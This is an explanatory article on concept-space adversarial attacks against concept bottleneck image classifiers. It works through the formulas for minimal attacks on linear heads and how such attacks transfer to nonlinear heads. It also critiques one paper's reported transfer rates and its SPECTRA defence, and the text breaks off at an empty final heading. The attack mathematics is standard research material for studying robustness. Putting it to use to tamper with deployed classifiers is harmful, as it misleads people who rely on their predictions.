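# Do attacks computed for a linear head also fool nonlinear heads in concept bottleneck models?

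## What does it mean to attack a concept bottleneck model in concept space?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts a set of concepts that people can understand, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A CBM for bird photographs might estimate whether the bird has a curved beak, striped wings and a long tail, and then pick a species from these estimates. Researchers build CBMs mainly so that users can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that the model got wrong.

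An attacker can exploit the same openness. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) describes a model that classifies a hawk as a crane after someone switches "curved beak" to "straight beak". A concept-space attack changes concept values in this way to alter the predicted class. If the second step of the model is linear, a short formula gives the smallest attack that works. Many CBMs have a nonlinear second step, though, and an attack computed for a linear model may not fool them.

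### Encoder, concept vector and head

Systems for recognising faces and animals were already predicting attributes first in 2009, before end-to-end neural networks overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their method resizes one layer of an ordinary neural network to have one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the correct value of its concept. The part of the network up to that layer is the encoder, and the part after it is the head.

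The encoder maps an image to a concept vector c, a list of K numbers that usually lie between 0 and 1. For the hawk, c might be (0.9, 0.3, 0.4): a curved beak is very likely, striped wings are unlikely, and the tail could go either way. The head maps c to one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A linear head multiplies each concept by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose it computes

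hawk score = 4 × beak + 1 × stripes

crane score = 1 + 1 × stripes + 2 × tail

The hawk score is then 3.9 and the crane score is 2.1, so the head predicts "hawk". The head has no other input, so anyone who controls the concept vector also controls the prediction.

How Koh and colleagues trained the head matters for attacks. They trained the head of their "independent" models on the true concept labels, which for birds are all 0 or 1. For "sequential" models they trained it on the encoder's predictions, and for "joint" models they trained the encoder and head together. An attack often produces in-between values such as 0.55. For such a value, a linear head's output is a weighted average of its outputs for 0 and 1, but a nonlinear head trained only on zeros and ones could output almost anything.

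The scale of the concepts also matters. In the sequential and joint bird models, the head's inputs are logits, the unbounded scores that a sigmoid turns into probabilities. A head that is linear in logits is not linear in probabilities. Distances also differ between the two scales. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.59 moves the logit by about 0.36, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 moves the logit by about 2.4. The "smallest change that alters the class" is therefore only well defined once the scale is specified.

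### Which heads are in use

Koh and colleagues tested a linear head on one task and a nonlinear head on another. For birds, they used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. The encoder was an Inception-v3 image network, and the head was a single linear layer. For knees, they used 36,369 x-ray observations with 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The encoder was a smaller image network, ResNet-18, and the head was a three-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function.

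However, the knee model predicts arthritis severity as a number, so it has no classes to flip unless someone rounds the number to a grade. The founding paper on CBMs therefore doesn't include the case that matters here, a nonlinear head that chooses between classes.

When Koh and colleagues replaced the MLP in the knee model with a linear layer, accuracy stayed about the same, but replacing predicted concepts with their true values helped the linear version less. They could not explain why. Correcting a concept is different from attacking it, but the result suggests that two heads that agree on ordinary inputs may respond differently to the same edit.

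Linear heads are still the norm. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in the Bottle*, surveyed the field and sorted 108 works by several design choices, including the type of head:

| Head | Works |
|---|---|
| Linear only | 70 |
| MLP only | 16 |
| Linear and MLP | 1 |
| Symbolic (such as logical rules) | 6 |
| Graph neural network | 3 |
| Large language model | 3 |
| Miscellaneous | 9 |

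Researchers usually choose a linear head for readability, since each weight shows how much a concept counts for or against a class. An MLP can capture combinations of concepts but is harder to inspect. Ten of the 16 MLP-only works date from 2025 or 2026, but so do half of all the works in the table. The count probably understates nonlinear heads a little because it lists Koh and colleagues under "linear" and leaves out their knee model.

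Sridhar restricts the attack formula to linear heads partly because they are so common in practice. They are also common in the survey, but more than a third of the surveyed works use other kinds of head, which are not all nonlinear in the same way. An MLP's output usually changes gradually as a concept changes, while a decision tree compares concepts with thresholds (such as whether "curved beak" is above 0.5), so its output stays flat and then jumps.

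*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) studies a CBM whose head uses a probabilistic circuit. The head multiplies the probability of each combination of attributes by the probability of the class given that combination, then sums over all combinations. The probability of a combination is the product of the separate attribute probabilities. The class score is therefore linear in the probabilities of any one attribute with the others held fixed, but can be nonlinear when several attributes change at once.

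### Adversarial attacks and the margin

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a model's prediction, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies this as an "evasion attack", meaning an attack on a model that has already been trained. The most familiar perturbation is a faint pattern added to the pixels of a photograph. In concept space, the perturbation is a vector δ that the attacker adds to c.

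An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to make it predict one particular class. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes both for images. The untargeted method changes the pixels in the direction that raises the model's error on the true class, and the targeted method changes them to make a chosen class more likely, such as the class with the lowest predicted probability.

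For concept-space attacks it helps to boil the head down to a single number. Let y be the original class and t the target. The margin function is

m(c) = (score of t at c) − (score of y at c)

The margin m(c) is negative before the attack and turns positive once the target overtakes the original class. For the hawk, with crane as the target, m(c) = 1 − 4 × beak + 2 × tail. Stripes don't appear in the formula because they have the same weight for both classes. At the start, m is −1.8. Lowering "curved beak" from 0.9 to 0.4 raises m to +0.2, which changes the prediction from hawk to crane.

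The gradient of the margin lists the margin's slope for each concept, which in this example gives (−4, 0, 2). These slopes are the same at every concept vector when the head is linear, but they can change as the attack proceeds when the head is nonlinear, and this change causes most of the difficulty.

With more than two classes, a positive margin is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack must raise the target's score above that of every other class. If "crane" scores above "hawk" but "heron" scores above both, the prediction changes from "hawk" to "heron" rather than to the target, "crane".

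Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, but can still build a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real one. This can work because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another.

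### Editing the concepts or editing the image

The most direct way for an attacker to change concepts is through the mechanism that CBMs provide for human corrections. In the setting that Koh and colleagues had in mind, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray can overwrite that concept, and the head recomputes the prediction. Someone with malicious access to the same controls could overwrite concepts at will, and the encoder would offer no protection because the edit comes after it.

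Even this attacker has to keep the edited values between 0 and 1 if the concepts are probabilities. Some interfaces are much more restrictive. In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, a correction covered a whole group of related concepts, such as all the wing colours, and in the models that used logits it set each one to a fixed high or low value. Such an interface would not allow an attack that requires "curved beak" to be exactly 0.4.

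Most attackers could change only the image, so they would have to find pixels that make the encoder output the concept values they want. Such pixels may not exist within the permitted amount of change. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) makes the same distinction for well-meaning users, who can either correct a predicted concept or edit the raw input to toggle it.

Papers on attacking CBMs do not always mean the same attacker, even when they use similar words:

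- Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, change the image so that the predicted concepts are wrong while the class stays the same. A knee x-ray might suddenly show "bone spurs" with no change in the severity grade. This is close to the opposite of the attack on the hawk.
- Chen and Zhao assume a white-box attacker who makes a limited change to the image so that one or more attributes come out wrong. The class may or may not change as a result.
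- Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, call the bottleneck a "new attack interface" and report on "concept-space attacks". The concepts they edit belong to an image generator, which then produces a new picture for the classifier. The classifier's own concept vector changes only through its encoder.

The abstract of Sridhar's paper describes perturbations to input pixels, but the attack formula takes the concept vector as given and changes it directly. Below, "concept-space attack" means a direct change to the classifier's own concept vector unless otherwise noted.

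### Three things called transfer

An attack transfers if it was computed on one model and also fools another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes transfer between neural networks from transfer between different learning techniques, such as from a support vector machine to a neural network. For CBMs, "transfer" can refer to at least three procedures, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

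In a local-gradient attack, the attacker works on the nonlinear head itself, without a second model. The attacker computes the gradient of the head's margin at the hawk's concept vector, treats the head as linear with those slopes, and applies the linear formula. The attack therefore transfers from a linear approximation of the head to the head itself. The slopes are exact at the starting point, so the attack's success depends only on whether they stay accurate enough on the way to the boundary between the classes.

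A surrogate attack uses a linear head trained separately on the same concepts and classes. The attacker computes δ from the surrogate's weights and then tries it on the nonlinear head. The attack can fail because the nonlinear head curves, as before, or because that head may have learned to rely on different concepts. If the surrogate separates hawks from cranes by the beak and the MLP does so mainly by the tail, δ points in the wrong direction even before curvature matters.

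The remaining procedure computes an attack on one model and tests it on another with a different encoder. One encoder may give the hawk's beak a value of 0.9 and another 0.6, so the same δ is added to different starting values. If the models use different lists of concepts, δ cannot be applied. An attack on the image avoids that problem but must also work against the second encoder. Attacks can fail to transfer between whole models even when both heads are linear, and a successful transfer between two linear heads is not evidence about nonlinear ones.

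Sridhar switches between these meanings. In the passage on multi-layer heads, Sridhar explains how to linearise a head with its own gradient, then supports this with a success rate for "linear attacks" on nonlinear classifiers. That phrase could equally describe a surrogate attack. Sridhar later defends the same linear analysis with a transfer rate "between different architectures", which could mean different heads, different encoders or both.

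### Counting successes

The transfer rate is Q/P, where P is the number of attacks that fool the model they were computed on and Q is the number of those that also fool the target model. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls this the fooling rate and describes it as the most popular measure of transfer.

The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the linear head that also fool the nonlinear head. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 birds, fools the linear head on 800, and fools the nonlinear head on 600 of those 800. The transfer rate is 75%, while dividing by all 1,000 attempts would give 60%. If a weaker attack fooled the linear head on only 400 birds and the nonlinear head on 300 of those, the transfer rate would still be 75%, but the other figure would drop to 30%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) prefers to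 divide by successful attacks on the source model because dividing by all attempts mixes transfer with the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on that model.

In a local-gradient attack, the source model is the linear approximation of the nonlinear head. An attack that aims past the approximation's decision boundary fools the approximation by construction, so the transfer rate equals the success rate on the nonlinear head.

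A reported rate also needs a definition of success. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports separate rates for untargeted attacks, where any misclassification counts, and for targeted attacks, where the test is stricter because both models must predict the chosen class. The rate should also exclude birds that the nonlinear head misclassified before the attack. Otherwise, a hawk that this head already classified as a "crane" would count as a success. The rate also means little without the size of δ, because an attack that goes well beyond the linear boundary can tolerate a larger difference between the two heads' boundaries than one that stops just past it.

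## How is the smallest attack on a linear head computed?

A linear head computes its class scores as g(c) = Wc + b. Each class has its own row of weights in W and its own constant in b, so the score of class t is w_t · c + b_t. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.) The margin of the target t over the original class y is then

m(c) = (w_t − w_y) · c + (b_t − b_y)

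Adding δ to the concept vector raises the margin by (w_t − w_y) · δ. The target and original classes tie when this increase equals |m(c)|, the amount by which the target's score starts below the original class's.

### The shortest way to the boundary

The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and it only gets that large when both point in the same direction. Any δ that closes the gap must therefore have a length of at least

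|m(c)| / ‖w_t − w_y‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for ordinary Euclidean length. Exactly one δ is this short, and it points along w_t − w_y:

δ = (|m(c)| / ‖w_t − w_y‖²) × (w_t − w_y)

The points where the two classes tie form a flat boundary, and δ moves the input straight to the nearest point on it. Skaf (2005) used the same projection in a worked example on convex optimisation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) attacks neural networks by applying the formula repeatedly and recomputing the slopes after each step. The "single-constraint solution" in Sridhar's paper is also this projection.

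For an example, take a new head for the same three concepts (curved beak, striped wings, long tail). The hawk's concept vector is (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), the crane's weights minus the hawk's are (−2, 1, 2), and the crane's constant is 0.5 lower than the hawk's. Then:

m = −2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.9

‖w_t − w_y‖ = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3

distance = 0.9 / 3 = 0.3

δ = (0.9 / 9) × (−2, 1, 2) = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.2)

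At the new concept vector, (0.7, 0.3, 0.8), the margin is exactly zero, so the two classes tie and the attacker has to go slightly further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the change by 1.02, which would give the crane a lead of 0.018 here. Sridhar instead requires the target to lead by a small fixed amount ε, which adds ε / ‖w_t − w_y‖ to the length of the change, regardless of the distance to the boundary.

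*Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020) lists three possible results when an attack overshoots: the point stays in the target class, returns to the original class or enters another class. On a linear head, the point can enter another class but can't return to the original one, because the margin keeps rising along δ.

"Smallest" also depends on how the attacker measures size. If size is the largest change to any one concept, the smallest attack changes all three concepts by 0.18. If size is the sum of the changes, the smallest attack changes a single concept, one of the most influential, for example by lowering "curved beak" by 0.45. The Euclidean attack lies in between, with a largest change of 0.2 and a sum of 0.5. Below, "smallest" means smallest in Euclidean length.

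### When any wrong class will do

With C classes, an untargeted attacker computes the distance to a tie between the original class and each of the other C − 1 classes, then uses the δ for the shortest distance. This method is exact because that δ makes the nearest class's score equal to the original class's, while any shorter change would leave every other class's score below it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region where the head predicts the original class as a polyhedron, and the attack moves toward its nearest face. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) prove a lower bound on the change needed to alter a smooth classifier's prediction. They show that for linear classifiers the bound equals this minimum over rival classes.

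At the nearest decision boundary, no third class can score higher than the original class, because the attack would have had to cross the third class's boundary first. The formula therefore also gives the smallest targeted attack when the target is the class across the nearest boundary, but it can fail for other targets.

### When the attacker wants one particular class

Suppose the head also has a heron class. The heron's weights minus the hawk's are (−1, 1, 3), and its constant is 1.8 lower than the hawk's. The heron's score starts 0.7 below the hawk's, and its boundary with the hawk is 0.21 away, closer than the crane's. At (0.7, 0.3, 0.8), where the crane's and hawk's scores are equal, the heron's score is already 0.2 higher than both, so the head predicts heron.

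Going further in the same direction would not help, because it raises the crane and heron scores equally. Repeating the calculation would not help either. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a targeted version of DeepFool that moves towards the chosen class's boundary at every step. With a linear head, the first step already reaches the boundary between hawk and crane, and the calculation does not include the heron score.

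The correct method is to include every rival. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, writes the targeted attack as a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared length under a list of linear inequalities. Here there is one inequality for each class k other than the target:

minimise ‖δ‖² subject to (w_t − w_k) · δ ≥ (score of k − score of t, both at c)

For the crane, the two inequalities are:

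- against the hawk: −2δ₁ + δ₂ + 2δ₃ ≥ 0.9
- against the heron: −δ₁ − δ₃ ≥ 0.2

The smallest change that satisfies both is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.1), with a length of about 0.33. It leads to (0.6, 0.3, 0.7), where all three classes tie. Going slightly further makes crane the predicted class.

Chan calls targeted attacks easier to analyse because the set of successful points is convex, while for untargeted attacks it isn't. But the smallest untargeted attack is easier to compute by hand. It has to satisfy at least one of several inequalities, so its size is the distance to the nearest boundary. A targeted attack has to satisfy all its inequalities at once, and the distances to the individual boundaries don't determine the distance to the nearest point that does so.

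### The pseudoinverse shortcut

Sridhar sets up the same quadratic program but solves it with a formula. The inequalities have the form Aδ ≥ r, where each row of A holds the weight differences for one rival and r holds the gaps to close (plus ε). Sridhar's solution is δ = A⁺r, where A⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of A, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when A isn't square. The algorithm returns this solution by default, under the name "Optimal Concept-Space Attack", and offers the single-constraint formula as an alternative that takes less computation.

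The pseudoinverse generally doesn't give the smallest attack. Stanford University's *Least-norm solutions of underdetermined equations* shows that it gives the shortest δ satisfying the equations Aδ = r when the rows of A are independent (no row is a combination of the others). But the attack only needs to satisfy the inequalities. Turning them into equations forces every rival's score to equal the target's (or to be exactly ε below it), even if that rival was already far behind.

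The pseudoinverse can give a longer attack than necessary. Lowering the heron's constant by another 0.6 makes its score start 0.4 below the crane's. The heron then no longer affects the smallest targeted attack, which is again the original change (−0.2, 0.1, 0.2), with a length of 0.3. The pseudoinverse instead gives (0, 0.1, 0.4), with a length of 0.41. This change leaves the beak as it is and lengthens the tail twice as much, because it also makes the heron's score equal the crane's, which the attack doesn't require.

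According to *Convex polyhedron*, a set of online notes on optimisation, the smallest attack is a sum of the rows of A, each multiplied by a number that is zero or positive. The pseudoinverse solution is also a sum of the rows, with multipliers (AAᵀ)⁻¹r, but these can be negative, so the shortcut is right only when none of them is. The multipliers are 0.1 and 0.1 in the first heron example, where the pseudoinverse gives the smallest attack, but 0.1 and −0.2 in the second, where it doesn't. The general problem has no closed formula, according to the notes, but numerical methods solve it well. These methods need to find only one multiplier per rival species, or 14 for the 15 bird species in Sridhar's experiments.

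The error can also make a model look harder to attack than it is. Sridhar measures robustness by the length of the shortest attack over all targets. The single-constraint formula gives this length exactly, apart from ε. If the rows are independent, the pseudoinverse gives an equal or greater length.

The pseudoinverse attack can fail when there are more rivals than concepts. Sridhar's setup has 14 rivals and 312 concepts, but Koh and colleagues used 200 species and 112 concepts, which would give 199 equations in 112 unknowns. Boyd and Lall's *Least-squares* explains that such a system usually has no exact solution, and that the least-squares method finds the compromise with the smallest total squared error. Suppose there are one concept and two rivals, and raising the concept by δ raises the target's score by δ relative to both rivals. The target trails the first rival by 0.4 and leads the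 second by 0.2. The attacker needs δ = 0.4, but the pseudoinverse averages 0.4 and −0.2 and returns 0.1, so the attack fails even on the linear head.

### A fragile place to transfer from

When the pseudoinverse attack works on a linear head with 15 species and independent rows, the other 14 species all score only ε below the target. If another head gives any of them a slightly higher score than the linear head does, that head won't predict the target.

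As a rough estimate, suppose the second head's scores at that point equal the linear head's plus independent random errors, with the same spread for every class, and that ε is negligible. Each of the 15 classes is then equally likely to score highest, so a targeted attack transfers one time in 15. From a point where only the target and the original class are tied, and the others score far lower, it would transfer half the time.

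A tie among many classes helps an untargeted attack. The original class comes out on top only one time in 15, so the attack would transfer the other 14 times. Real heads don't spread their errors this evenly, but the same δ could have a very low or very high transfer rate depending on which successes the experimenter counts.

### Keeping concept values between 0 and 1

None of these formulas keeps the concept values within their allowed range. Sridhar defines the values as lying between 0 and 1 but does not apply that limit to the attack. With 312 concepts, a change that stays within the range has a norm of at most √312, or about 17.7, yet Sridhar reports a minimal perturbation norm of over 4,200 for one defended model.

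Clipping keeps concept values in range by replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, but it can make the attack fail. In the earlier example with only hawks and cranes, suppose "long tail" starts at 0.9 and the crane's constant is 1.1 lower than the hawk's. The margin is still −0.9 and the formula still gives (−0.2, 0.1, 0.2), which would raise "long tail" to 1.1. Clipping it to 1.0 leaves the crane's score 0.2 below the hawk's, so the head still predicts hawk.

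Because the tail can rise by only 0.1, the other concepts have to change more. Hein and Andriushchenko give the exact solution for one rival, which is to multiply w_t − w_y by a number λ, clip the result, and raise λ until the clipped change reaches the boundary. In the example, λ rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The beak falls by 0.28, the stripes rise by 0.14 and the tail rises by 0.1, which gives the point (0.62, 0.34, 1.0) and a length of 0.33. Finding λ takes little more time than sorting the concepts. Croce and Hein (2019) built an image attack on this exact projection in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. They describe DeepFool, by contrast, as projecting first and clipping afterwards. For a targeted attack against several rivals, the limits become extra inequalities in the quadratic program.

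No permitted change is enough if the target class scores below the original class even in its best case, where every concept that favours it is at 1 and every concept that counts against it is at 0. In the example, this would happen if the crane's constant were more than 3 below the hawk's.

If the interface only sets concepts fully on or off, an attacker facing a single rival class can rank the switches by how much each one raises the margin, then make them in that order until the target leads. This uses the fewest switches that work, but it usually moves the concepts well past the boundary. With the original head and a hawk at (1, 0, 0), the crane trails by 2.5. Switching the beak and the tail adds 4, so the crane leads by 1.5, compared with 0.018 from the 1.02 multiplier. Zhang and colleagues also flip whole concepts in their image generator, but they pick the concepts at random, so their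 flip tests measure the effect of typical edits rather than the smallest successful one.

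## What success rates have been reported for concept bottleneck models?

Sridhar reports two success rates in support of the linear analysis: more than 85% for linear attacks on nonlinear classifiers, and 73% for attacks "between different architectures". The paper does not describe the experiments behind either rate. It does describe experiments on a linear head, but their results contradict each other in several places, which makes the two rates harder to trust.

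### The documented experiments

Sridhar used 15 of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. Each photograph has labels for 312 yes-or-no attributes, which serve as the concepts. In the encoder, a ResNet-18 network pretrained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs reduces each image to 512 numbers, which a linear layer and a sigmoid turn into 312 concept values between 0 and 1. The head is a single linear layer that turns the concept values into 15 class scores. Sridhar trained the encoder and head together for 50 passes through the training images.

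The setup has no nonlinear head and no second encoder. Every result in the paper's tables comes from models with this one design.

### Two rates without an experiment

In the methods section's passage on heads with several layers, Sridhar writes that "linear attacks transfer to nonlinear classifiers with high effectiveness" and gives the first rate, over 85% "in our experiments".

Sridhar reports the second rate, "73% attack transferability between different architectures", in a passage on limitations near the end of the paper. He takes it as support for using the linear analysis on more complex models. The same passage lists nonlinear classifiers as future work, which would be odd if the paper had already tested them.

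Neither rate appears in the results section or in a table. The paper does not say:

- which nonlinear heads it tested, or how it trained them
- how many attacks it tried, and how large they were
- whether the attacks were targeted, and which of the two attack formulas produced them
- whether the attacked models included any trained with the paper's defence
- how often random noise of the same size would have changed the prediction

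If both rates measure how often attacks computed for a linear head also fool a nonlinear one, the gap of at least 12 percentage points between them is unexplained. If the 73% refers to models with different encoders, it is weak evidence about nonlinear heads.

### How much the missing details matter

A success rate is more precise when it is measured over more attacks. If Sridhar tried 20 attacks and 18 worked, the rate would be 90%, which counts as "over 85%", but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%. For 73 successes in 100 attacks, the interval would run from about 63% to 81%.

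The attack formula could matter even more. The paper's default formula, the pseudoinverse, usually leaves all 15 classes nearly tied. By the rough estimate given earlier, such an attack would transfer about 93% of the time if any wrong class counted as a success, but only 7% of the time if it had to produce the chosen target. A success rate above 85% would therefore not be surprising for untargeted attacks.

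A comparison with random noise would show whether the direction of the attack matters or only its size. With 312 concepts, a random change typically moves the concept vector towards a given boundary by only about 1/18 of the change's length. Sridhar reports a norm of 0.46 for the smallest attacks on the undefended model. If this is the Euclidean norm, random noise of that size would move a typical bird's concept vector only about 0.03 towards the nearest boundary and would almost never succeed. A success rate of 85% for attacks this small would therefore be strong evidence that the two heads respond to the same changes.

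Larger attacks are more likely to succeed by chance. Random noise of length 8 would cross a flat boundary 0.46 away about one time in six, and it could also cross other boundaries nearby. If Sridhar used attacks of that size, some would have succeeded regardless of the linear head's weights.

### The search for another measurement

The paper does not link to any code, and searches up to December 2026 found no released code or later version. They also found no other measured success rate for attacks transferred from a linear to a nonlinear head in a CBM.

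Sridhar presents the work as the first systematic study of concept-level attacks on CBMs. Sinha and colleagues had described theirs as "the first systematic study on malicious attacks" against these models in 2022. The two papers' attacks have different targets, so both claims could be defended, but Sridhar does not cite the earlier work or compare results with it.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) gives no transfer rates either. Under its heading for attacks in concept space, it lists only backdoor attacks and a defence against them. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that a particular set of concept values, the trigger, later makes the model predict a class of the attacker's choice. Fooling a head that nobody has tampered with is a different problem.

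Zhang and colleagues compared the robustness of a CBM and an ordinary classifier, both of which used a ResNet-50 network. They ran a gradient-based attack through an image generator and each classifier in turn. The CBM was more robust than the ordinary classifier when the attack changed the generator's random input, but less robust when it changed the generator's concepts. The paper's main results do not include an attack computed for one head and tested on another.

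### Two heads on one encoder

The closest evidence comes from Chen and Zhao, who put two heads on the same encoder. Neither head is linear, but the experiment shows that two heads can respond differently to the same disturbed concepts.

In MNIST-Add5, one of Chen and Zhao's tasks, each image shows five handwritten digits and the model has to predict their sum. The digits are the concepts. Chen and Zhao restricted the combinations of digits so that any two combinations with different sums differ in all five places. If the encoder misreads one digit, the other four are still enough to identify the sum.

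The first head is the probabilistic circuit described earlier, which adds up the contributions of exact combinations. When the encoder misclassifies a digit, most of the probability moves to a combination that never occurs in the data and may contribute very little to the correct sum. The second head, Chen and Zhao's RNPC, uses the same circuit but groups combinations by class. A combination that differs from one of a class's usual combinations in at most two digits still counts towards that class.

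The two heads are 99.40% and 99.51% accurate on normal images. Chen and Zhao then changed the pixels to make the encoder misread one digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.11, the first head's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%.

The attack is computed from the encoder alone, so both heads receive the same disturbed concepts. It causes errors on more than 60% of images with the first head and on fewer than 20% with RNPC, so at most about a third of the images that fool the first head can also fool RNPC.

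The result shows that two heads with similar accuracy on normal images can behave differently under attack, even when their encoders are identical. It doesn't apply to every pair of heads. Chen and Zhao designed RNPC to withstand this kind of error, and on a dataset of faces the two heads performed almost the same under attack.

Chen and Zhao also tested an ordinary CBM with a linear head, which did worse than both circuits. They suggest that its head may be part of the reason. However, this CBM had its own encoder, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the head from that of the encoder.

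*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared a linear head with a two-layer head, both trained under identical conditions with errors in the concept labels. The linear head scored 74.3, 50.3 and 4.0 in three settings, and the two-layer head scored 73.5, 47.4 and 3.6. These results, which the paper calls preliminary, suggest that a nonlinear head can be more sensitive to mistakes in its training data. They don't show how either head responds to an attack after training.

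### How SPECTRA is supposed to work

Most of Sridhar's results concern a defence called SPECTRA. These do not measure transfer, but they are the only detailed numbers in the paper, so they give some indication of how carefully it reports measurements.

Training a model means adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss. SPECTRA adds this term to the loss for each bird:

stability loss = −log(1 + ‖δ‖²)

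Here δ is the attack that the linear formula gives for that bird. The term is about −0.09 when δ has length 0.3 and about −2.3 when δ has length 3. Sridhar multiplies the term by a strength λs and adds it to the usual penalties for predicting the wrong concepts and the wrong class. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving the boundaries between classes further from the birds.

The algorithm computes δ from each bird's concept labels, not from the encoder's predictions. The stability term therefore acts directly only on the head.

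Sridhar reports the perturbation norm, which is the length of δ, and each bird's attackability score, which is 1 divided by that length. A high score means that a small change is enough. The table below gives the main rows of the paper's results, and its last column is 1 divided by the reported norm.

| λs | Accuracy | Attackability | Norm | 1 ÷ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 72.2% | 2.196 | 0.46 | 2.174 |
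| 0.004 | 77.3% | 1.736 | 0.58 | 1.724 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 0.507 | 1.97 | 0.508 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 0.070 | 14.30 | 0.070 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 0.004 | 236.07 | 0.004 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 0.000 | 4,249.58 | 0.000 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 0.000 | 49,129,937 | 0.000 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 0.000 | 36,764,692 | 0.000 |

### Where the numbers disagree

No model in the table matches the abstract's claim that SPECTRA raises the norm from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. The model with a norm of 4,249.58 has an accuracy of 61.6%, 10.6 percentage points below the baseline. The model with 70.2% accuracy, which Sridhar recommends for practical use, has a norm of 14.30.

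Other parts of the text don't match the table either. The results section gives a norm of over 4,000 at λs = 0.092, where the table has 236.07. The introduction reports attackability falling from 3.8054 to 0.0005, but the table starts at 2.196.

Even the loss of accuracy from the recommended setting is uncertain. The full collection has about 59 photographs per species, so 15 species would have roughly 900. If half were used for testing, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, as large as the drop from 72.2% to 70.2%. The most accurate model in the table uses a very weak defence (λs = 0.004), and the recommended model is 7.1 points below it. Sridhar does not explain why accuracy peaks there or report repeated training runs.

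The attackability column adds no information because it matches 1 divided by the norm in every row, apart from rounding. If each column were averaged separately over many birds, they would not normally match this way. For example, if one bird needs a change of 0.2 and another a change of 0.8, the average norm is 0.5, and 1 divided by that is 2. But the birds' attackability scores are 5 and 1.25, which average 3.125. The match suggests that Sridhar calculated one column from the other. The higher attackability in the introduction may be an average of the birds' individual scores, but the paper doesn't say so.

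### Norms that do not fit in the concept space

Norms as large as 4,249.58 and 49 million can't be the smallest changes that alter a prediction, because no two concept vectors in this model can be more than about 17.7 apart. The model at λs = 0.100 classifies 61.6% of birds correctly, so if the 15 species are about equally common, it must predict at least ten of them. For any bird, there is then another within about 17.7 that the head assigns to a different species, and an attacker could change the prediction by copying that bird's concept values.

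The table calls its measure the "relative" perturbation norm, so Sridhar may have divided the length by another quantity. The paper doesn't define the term, and the abstract omits "relative". To turn a length of at most 17.7 into 4,249.58, the divisor would have to be smaller than about 0.004. It couldn't be the length of the bird's labelled concept vector, because that is at least 1 if the bird has any of the attributes.

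Another possible explanation is the attack formula, which requires a fixed lead ε and so adds ε / ‖w_t − w_y‖ to the norm of the attack. If training halves all the weights and constants in the head, the predictions and boundaries stay the same, but this added term doubles. Repeated halving can therefore make the calculated norm arbitrarily large without making the prediction any harder to change.

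SPECTRA encourages this kind of shrinkage. Shrinking the weights can raise the usual classification penalty, but only to about 2.7, the value for a head that gives all 15 classes nearly equal scores. The stability term can fall without limit. Sridhar states that training the head is certain to converge because the loss is convex, but for any positive λs the total loss has no minimum to converge to. The paper does not report the size of the weights, so it is unclear whether shrinkage caused the huge norms.

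The formula also does not account for which side of the boundary a bird is on. If the head already classifies a hawk as a crane, the formula returns the distance back to the boundary, and SPECTRA lowers the loss by pushing the hawk further into the crane region. The true smallest change for that bird is zero, since the prediction is already wrong.

Even the norm of 14.30 at the recommended setting seems too large to be an ordinary Euclidean distance. Two birds that far apart would differ completely on about 204 of the 312 attributes. Many attributes are alternatives, such as different colours for the same wing, so most are absent in any one bird. Two birds with fewer than 100 attributes each can differ on fewer than 200. If the head assigns such a pair to different classes, an attacker can change one bird's attributes to match the other's with a change smaller than 14.30.

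Sridhar concludes that SPECTRA makes attacks "computationally infeasible", and also argues that attacks with larger norms in concept space require larger changes to the pixels. But a norm measures the size of a change, not the computation needed to find it. The linear formula takes the same number of steps whether the norm is 0.46 or 4,249.58.

### What the two rates can be cited for

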